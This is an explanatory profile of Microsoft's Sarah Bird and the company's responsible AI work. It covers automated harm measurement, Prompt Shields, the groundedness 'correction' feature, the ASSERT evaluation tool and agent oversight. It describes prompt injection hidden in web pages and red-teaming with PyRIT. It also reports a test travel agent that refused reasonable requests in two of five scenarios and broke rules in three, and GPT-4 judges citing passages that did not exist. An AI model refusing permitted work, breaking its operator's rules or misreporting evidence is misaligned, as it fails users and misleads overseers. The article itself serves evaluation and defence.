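Testers who try to break a chatbot can show that it sometimes produces hate speech, but not how often. Without a rate, engineers cannot tell whether a new filter has helped. Experts can read conversations and score them, but too slowly for a product that changes daily.

Bird told CTech that GPT-4 had made a faster method possible. Her colleagues rewrote the 20-page guidelines that expert linguists used to classify hate speech as instructions for the model, which could then label text "almost at human level quality". Wallach's applied scientists had spent the eight months before the Bing project on a framework for measuring unfairness, and they extended it to other harmful content. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, October 2023) describes much of this approach. Bird is sixteenth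 of its seventeen authors, next to Wallach. Four others share equal credit as lead authors, so she probably had a supervisory role.

The method has four steps:

1. Experts on a particular harm write templates for conversations that might bring it out, with blanks for names and topics.
2. A language model plays the user, following a completed template, and the model under test replies.
3. GPT-4 scores the conversation against the experts' written guidelines, which include examples and a definition of what counts as a defect.
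4. A program divides the number of defective conversations by the total. The result is the defect rate.

For example, experts might rate violent content from 1 to 10 and count anything rated 7 or higher as a defect. If 30 of 1,000 conversations reach 7, the defect rate is 3%. Lowering the cut-off to 6 could raise the rate without any change in the model, so the rate depends on a policy decision. That decision also depends on the product. In Wallach's example, a chatbot should never threaten violence but may describe it when recounting a film's plot.

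Magooda and colleagues tested the scoring on groundedness, or whether the documents given to the model support its answer. People and GPT-4 separately scored 266 answers from 1 to 5. Their scores matched exactly in 60% of cases, came within one point in 80.5% and within two in 93.6%. They differed by three or four points in the remaining cases, about 17 answers.

This result is hard to judge because the researchers did not measure how often two people agree with each other and made no allowance for agreement by chance. If both scorers had given a 5 to 70% of the answers at random, they would have agreed on a 5 in 49% of cases. The guidelines were also ambiguous. They reserved a score of 1 for answers that the document contradicts and gave a middle score to answers that it neither supports nor contradicts, although an invented detail that the document doesn't mention is just as ungrounded.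 The results are weaker than Bird's description, "almost at human level", but she was talking about hate speech, and Magooda and colleagues called their results preliminary.

They also used the method to compare three language models, which they did not name. GPT-4 played the user as well as the scorer. The defect rates for harmful content and for reproducing protected text were:

| Type of defect | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
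|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Song lyrics | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| News | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The clearest difference is in song lyrics, which Model 1 reproduced in 45.8% of tests, compared with 17.9% for each of the other two. Magooda and colleagues concluded that Models 2 and 3 were less likely to reproduce protected material, but those models reproduced text from books twice as often as Model 1. The small differences in violent and hateful content may be noise, since the researchers don't report how many conversations these rates are based on. Models 2 and 3 have identical rates for all three kinds of protected text, and the researchers suspected that their tests were too coarse to distinguish the two models.

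The templates were designed to bring out harm, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. A rate of 17% for violent content does not mean that a sixth of users will see any. A rate of 0% means only that the system failed none of the current tests, and Magooda and colleagues warned against reading it as zero risk. Even if 300 conversations chosen at random from real use contained no defect, the true rate could still be about 1%, and conversations built from templates are not a random sample. For example, a simulated user could easily have kept talking to Sydney for 15 turns, but only if an expert had thought to write that template.

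The researchers acknowledged other weaknesses. A simulated user may not write like real people, particularly those from some demographic groups, so the tests could miss harm to them. GPT-4 sometimes gave the same conversation different scores, so they scored it five or seven times and took the most common result. It also sometimes justified a score by citing parts of a conversation that did not exist. They advised readers to treat the measured amount of harm as a lower bound, reasoning that missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. This is a sensible precaution, but the measured amount could also be too high if GPT-4 counted harms based on passages that did not exist.

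The method was most useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same tests, which engineers need to do when they change a filter. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, which Wallach co-wrote, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) counted the method among newer approaches that improve on fixed lists of questions. They still saw large gaps, and called for monitoring after release and longer studies of people who talk to a chatbot repeatedly.

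## Work and public views as Chief Product Officer, up to December 2026

Bird probably became Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI between mid-2023 and March 2024. QCon New York introduced her as Responsible AI Lead for Azure AI in about June 2023, and the earliest known use of the new title is in a Verge article of 28 March 2024, which TechYes copied. In October 2024 Kertscher wrote that Bird had held the title for five years, perhaps counting from her return to Microsoft five years earlier, but O'Reilly listed her as a principal program manager in 2019.

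Microsoft still gave her this title in September 2026, and no news up to early December suggests that she has changed jobs. She remains site lead in New York. It is less clear whether she is still on Aether, Microsoft's internal ethics committee. She was a member by 2019, and a biography Microsoft published in May 2025 mentions the committee, but her current profile does not.

### Her post and the ones next to it

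In Microsoft's *FYAI*, a question-and-answer article from March 2025, Bird said her engineers have to find and reduce risks and also make their solutions easy for other people to apply.

She described how this works in an interview for Pioneers of AI, a Masters of Scale podcast, apparently recorded in the second half of 2025. Her example was prompt injection, an attack in which text given to an AI system leads it to ignore its developer's instructions. The text may come from the user, or an attacker may hide it in a web page that the system reads. When these attacks first appeared, her team had to define them, build tests to find where they worked, and develop defences. It then put the tests and defences into the platforms Microsoft's customers use.

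Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, runs the governance side. She signed the foreword to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). According to the report, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. It also carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, over 30% of which involved agents. Microsoft rewrote its Responsible AI Standard during the year. According to the company's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the new version has core requirements that always apply and others for particular situations, which the company can change as risks change.

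Crampton's governance work and Bird's engineering work overlap. Bird said "we" when she described the release reviews. She also said her experts cannot work on every product because Microsoft ships thousands of AI features a year. Teams building something standard follow known patterns, and her staff may see the result only at the final review. For new technology, the company's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, gets access first.

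Another group, Microsoft AI, develops the company's own MAI models. Mustafa Suleyman leads its superintelligence team, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). In September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for the MAI models, which it announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Bird's tools, by contrast, have to work with whichever model a customer picks, including models from other companies.

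### Safety tools for customers

A biography on Masters of Scale credits Bird and her team with the three best known of these tools. Azure AI Content Safety detects violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content so that developers can block it. Prompt Shields checks for prompt injection in user input and documents. Groundedness detection checks for statements that the source documents don't support. Microsoft's current product page for this family of tools is *Foundry Safety*.

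Microsoft introduced Prompt Shields and groundedness detection in March 2024, soon after people had used its image generator, Designer, to make explicit fakes of celebrities. Six months later, it added a feature to groundedness detection that caused more argument than any of the tools had.

### The dispute over "correction"

Groundedness detection could find an unsupported sentence, but developers could do little except block it. Removing a sentence sometimes left the rest of an answer incoherent, and customers asked what else they could do. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced a "correction" feature in response. When the detector flags a sentence, it sends a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the source document. If the document contains nothing relevant, the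 system may delete the sentence. Otherwise the model rewrites it to agree with the document. These steps take place before the user sees the answer.

Microsoft admitted in its announcement that worries about hallucinations, which are statements a language model makes up, had held back many uses of generative AI in fields such as medicine. It said that correction would help to unblock these uses.

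Outside researchers doubted that it could do so much. Windows Central's *Microsoft unveils new Correction tool to address AI hallucinations* quoted Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, who compared removing hallucinations from generative AI to "trying to eliminate hydrogen from water". In Euronews' *Microsoft claims new AI correction feature can fix hallucinations*, Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, said that the feature would probably reduce hallucinations but could not eliminate them with current models, and complained that Microsoft had not said how large the reduction was. Jesse Kommandeur, an analyst at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, read a paper on the method and found it promising, though probably still limited.

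Microsoft replied that correction brings an answer into line with the source documents but does not solve the problem of accuracy. This is a reasonable description of the feature, but it meets Keyes's objection by giving up the larger claim in the announcement, that the feature corrects hallucinations before users encounter them. A hospital needs summaries that are true as well as consistent with a file.

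An example in Microsoft's technical documentation, *Groundedness detection*, shows the difference. A user asks a bank's chatbot for the current interest rate. The chatbot answers 5%, but its source document reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The tool changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." If the document is out of date, the tool may have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and it has also dropped the date that would have warned the user.

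Dhar's request for a number has only a partial answer. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reported that in the best cases between 0.1% and 1% of the targeted inconsistencies remain after correction. The Decoder did not describe the test, and best-case figures give little idea of how the tool performs on ordinary documents.

Some critics also feared that the feature would give people a false sense of security. That could let more errors through even if the feature works fairly well. Suppose a hospital's summaries contain 100 unsupported sentences, and careful readers would catch 90 of them without the tool. The tool fixes 80, but readers now trust the summaries and catch only 5 of the remaining 20, so 15 errors get through instead of 10. These numbers are invented, and neither side offered evidence of how readers respond. Bird does take the general problem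 seriously. She told Masters of Scale that "people trust technology that they shouldn't", and that they tend to treat a machine they don't understand as an oracle.

In May 2026, twenty months after the announcement, Microsoft's documentation still labelled correction a preview, meaning that it was available but not fully released. Groundedness detection supported only English. The critics were right that correction was not a general solution.

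### ASSERT

A system can pass a groundedness check and still break the rules of the business that runs it. For example, a customer-service agent may have to pay small refunds, refer likely fraud to a person and refuse everything else, and no general test covers these rules. ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing) is an open-source tool that turns written requirements like these into tests. Microsoft released it on 2 June 2026 and announced it in *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026).

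Unlike the 2023 measurement method, ASSERT drafts the tests itself. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* explains the process using an agent that plans trips. The developer starts with a requirement in ordinary language, for example that the agent must respect the traveller's budget. A language model expands this into a taxonomy, a structured list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviours. Offering cheaper dates might be listed as acceptable, and agreeing to a trip that costs too much as unacceptable. Developers and policy experts can edit the list before the next step.

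ASSERT then writes test cases for these behaviours, some with ordinary users and some with users who try to cause trouble. The developer chooses which conditions to vary, such as the type of task, the type of user or which tools are working, and ASSERT spreads the cases across the combinations. Three types of task, two types of user and two sets of working tools give twelve combinations. Without this step, a language model asked for 100 tests might write only variations of the most obvious one.

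Next, ASSERT runs the cases and records what the agent does, including its searches and their results. A tester needs this record to tell an agent that looked up an air fare from one that invented a plausible fare, because both produce the same kind of final answer. Finally, an LLM judge, a language model used to score another system's output, marks each run as a pass or a failure. It gives its reason, the rule it applied and the step where the agent went wrong.

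Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house method that started from the same written requirements. The comparison covered three models and five behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unsafe health advice.

| What the researchers compared | ASSERT relative to the in-house method |
|---|---|
| Share of the intended behaviour covered | about 1.2 times |
| Cases in which a model did something worth inspecting | about 1.5 times |
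| Separation between stronger and weaker systems | more than 4 times |
| Cases in which every model behaved the same way | about half |
| Distinct patterns of failure | about 2 times |

The gain in coverage is modest. The gain in separation is more important, because a test that every system passes cannot help an engineer choose between two of them. But Microsoft gave only ratios, so a fourfold improvement could mean that the gap between two systems grew from 2 percentage points to 8, or from 10 to 40. Microsoft also built the method that ASSERT outperformed, and it considers the last figure in the table only a rough indication.

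In a separate check on more than ten types of behaviour, LLM judges typically agreed with people in 80 to 90% of cases, while people agreed with one another in about 90%. The 2023 study had no such comparison between people, so this is better evidence that a model can stand in for a human scorer. But this level of agreement doesn't make the defect rates accurate, especially when failures are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 runs contain a real failure and that the judge is wrong about 10% of the failed runs and 10% of the good ones. It will catch 27 of the failures but also flag 97 of the 970 good runs, so the measured defect rate will be 12.4% instead of 3%. If a new filter then cuts the real rate to 1%, the measured rate will fall only to 10.8%. An engineer could still see that the filter helped, but somebody deciding whether the product is safe enough to release would be relying on a rate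 that is far too high.

Microsoft tested the travel planner in five scenarios. The agent refused reasonable requests in two (40%) and broke a rule in three (60%). A team that saw only a combined score would miss that the agent was both too cautious and too lax, and might tighten its rules and make the refusals worse. The trial is a good argument for separate scores but a poor measurement of the agent, since three rule violations in five scenarios are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

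Microsoft acknowledges that the tool still produces vague tests from vague requirements, that simulated conversations can miss failures that occur only in real use, and that LLM judges can be unreliable when the difference between right and wrong behaviour is subtle. Judge models also vary in strictness. The company warns developers not to treat a good result as proof of compliance or a replacement for human review.

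Bird's profile credits "Sarah and her team" with releasing ASSERT. The 39 people thanked by name in the announcement include Hanna Wallach and Ahmed Magooda, who both worked on the 2023 method, but not Bird. She most likely oversaw the project, and there is no evidence that she designed it. Her profile also credits her team with the Agent Control Specification, an open standard for building safety controls into agents, which Microsoft released on the same day as ASSERT.

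### Safety, quality and speed

Bird's main public argument is that people will not get the benefits of AI unless engineers make it safe. She told Kertscher in 2024 that "you don't get to have the exciting AI future" otherwise. One of the practical benefits she has in mind is AI tutoring, which New York City schools use. She said that students who don't like to raise their hands in class will ask a chatbot for help.

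In March 2025 Bird said "I look at safety issues as a measure of quality", and she later told Masters of Scale that a product which regularly makes mistakes or strays from its task isn't finished. Interviewers often ask her whether safety slows products down. She thinks the question is badly framed, and that safety work causes delay when a company leaves it until the end. In December 2025 she spoke at a conference in San Francisco, and Axios covered her appearance in *AI customers demand responsible development, Microsoft exec says* (2025).

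This argument is persuasive for failures that customers notice. A bank will not keep paying for a chatbot that insults its clients. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on somebody else, such as a job applicant whom an employer's system wrongly rejects, because the employer may never find out. Bird also acknowledged that Microsoft needed years to build testing systems that could keep pace with its products, and few companies have had as much time or money to do the same.

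Bird favours sharing tools with smaller companies. When her interviewer suggested that she was opening up responsible AI to everyone, she replied, "That is my entire life's goal". She advised start-ups to use existing tools from Microsoft or open-source projects and focus their own effort on the risks specific to their field. They still need some people who understand the subject, since her team will not write tests for every specialised financial risk. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells some of the tools, though ASSERT is free to use with any company's models.

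### Testing, and AI that checks AI

Bird told Ray that testing is "the most important thing in responsible AI right now", in *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, a Microsoft article of September 2024. Wallach's measurements also help Microsoft's leaders decide whether a system is ready for release. By March 2026 Bird thought that evaluation might be the most important technical challenge of the coming decade, and that developers might come to spend more time designing tests than writing code, according to EIN Presswire's *Responsible AI at Scale* (2026), a press release about a podcast. The press release paraphrases her, so her own wording may have been more careful.

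She expects AI to do much of this testing, as it does in ASSERT. Microsoft's red team also has a tool, PyRIT, that turns one person's idea for an attack into many variants. Bird called herself "just horrible at red teaming" and said that even she can break a system with PyRIT, although it is not quite as clever as the experts.

A model may miss the same problems as the model it is checking. To guard against this, Bird has groups of experts regularly audit the automated tests against human ratings. The audits should catch a checking model that misjudges the cases it is given. They will not reveal a danger that neither the experts nor the model included in the tests, which is one reason Microsoft still pays people to attack its systems.

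### Agents, oversight and jobs

Bird is enthusiastic about agents. She told Masters of Scale that she wants to do more than chat with an AI system: "I want to assign it a task." She also explained why agents are harder to make safe. Each tool an agent uses is another route for prompt injection, and an agent can become confused during a long task and start doing something else. The main difficulty is that chatbots rely on the user to read each reply and notice mistakes, but agents are meant to work without somebody watching.

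She nevertheless insists that people must remain accountable for what AI systems do. For agents, she would move much of the human oversight to the testing stage, and have the agent ask a user or administrator for approval before a particularly risky step. People would not check every output, since "that would defeat the point with automation". She recognises that if an agent asks for approval too often, users will click "yes" as automatically as they accept cookies on a website. Microsoft has released Magentic-UI, a research project for studying which kinds of display help people stay in control.

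This plan depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If a person no longer reads each result, a failure that the tests missed may go unnoticed until it has done damage. The plan also requires somebody to decide in advance which steps are risky, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

Bird has mostly talked about the new jobs that AI creates. She said that Microsoft has hundreds of people working on responsible AI and that "most of those were not jobs even a few years ago". She thinks anyone who is good at breaking AI systems could join a red team, whatever their education. These jobs are a fair example of work that AI has created, but a few hundred specialists at one company are little evidence of its effect on employment in general. In a December 2024 interview with the Financial Times, *Microsoft's Sarah Bird*, she argued that developers should aim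 to augment human abilities, not replicate them.

### Loss of control, pauses and regulation

In the same interview Bird said core pieces were still missing from artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a broad range of subjects. One was an understanding of the physical world, according to an extract in OODA Loop's *Microsoft's Sarah Bird*. AI has advanced a great deal in the two years since, and she may have changed her mind. Asked in March 2025 when the next breakthrough would come, she said that as an engineer she focused on solving problems "rather than predicting when the next big breakthrough will happen".

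Bird told Masters of Scale that her colleagues were preparing to test whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. According to the 2026 press release, she urged caution about releasing the most powerful models openly.

Bird has made no known public statement on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, whether companies should pause its development, or which laws she would support. She has said that regulators and academics should be among those who help set standards, but not what the standards should be. Her closest known remark on control came at the end of the Masters of Scale interview, when she said, "I don't see it as creating some existential risk for us". She was answering a question about what it means to be human in a world with AI, and had just been talking about how it feels to connect with other people, so she may not have been thinking about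 extinction.

Microsoft has been more explicit. It warned in its 2026 transparency report that agents can increase the risk of "loss of effective control", and said it had updated its rules for its most capable models to address this. Crampton signed the foreword, and nothing in it shows whether Bird shares the concern.
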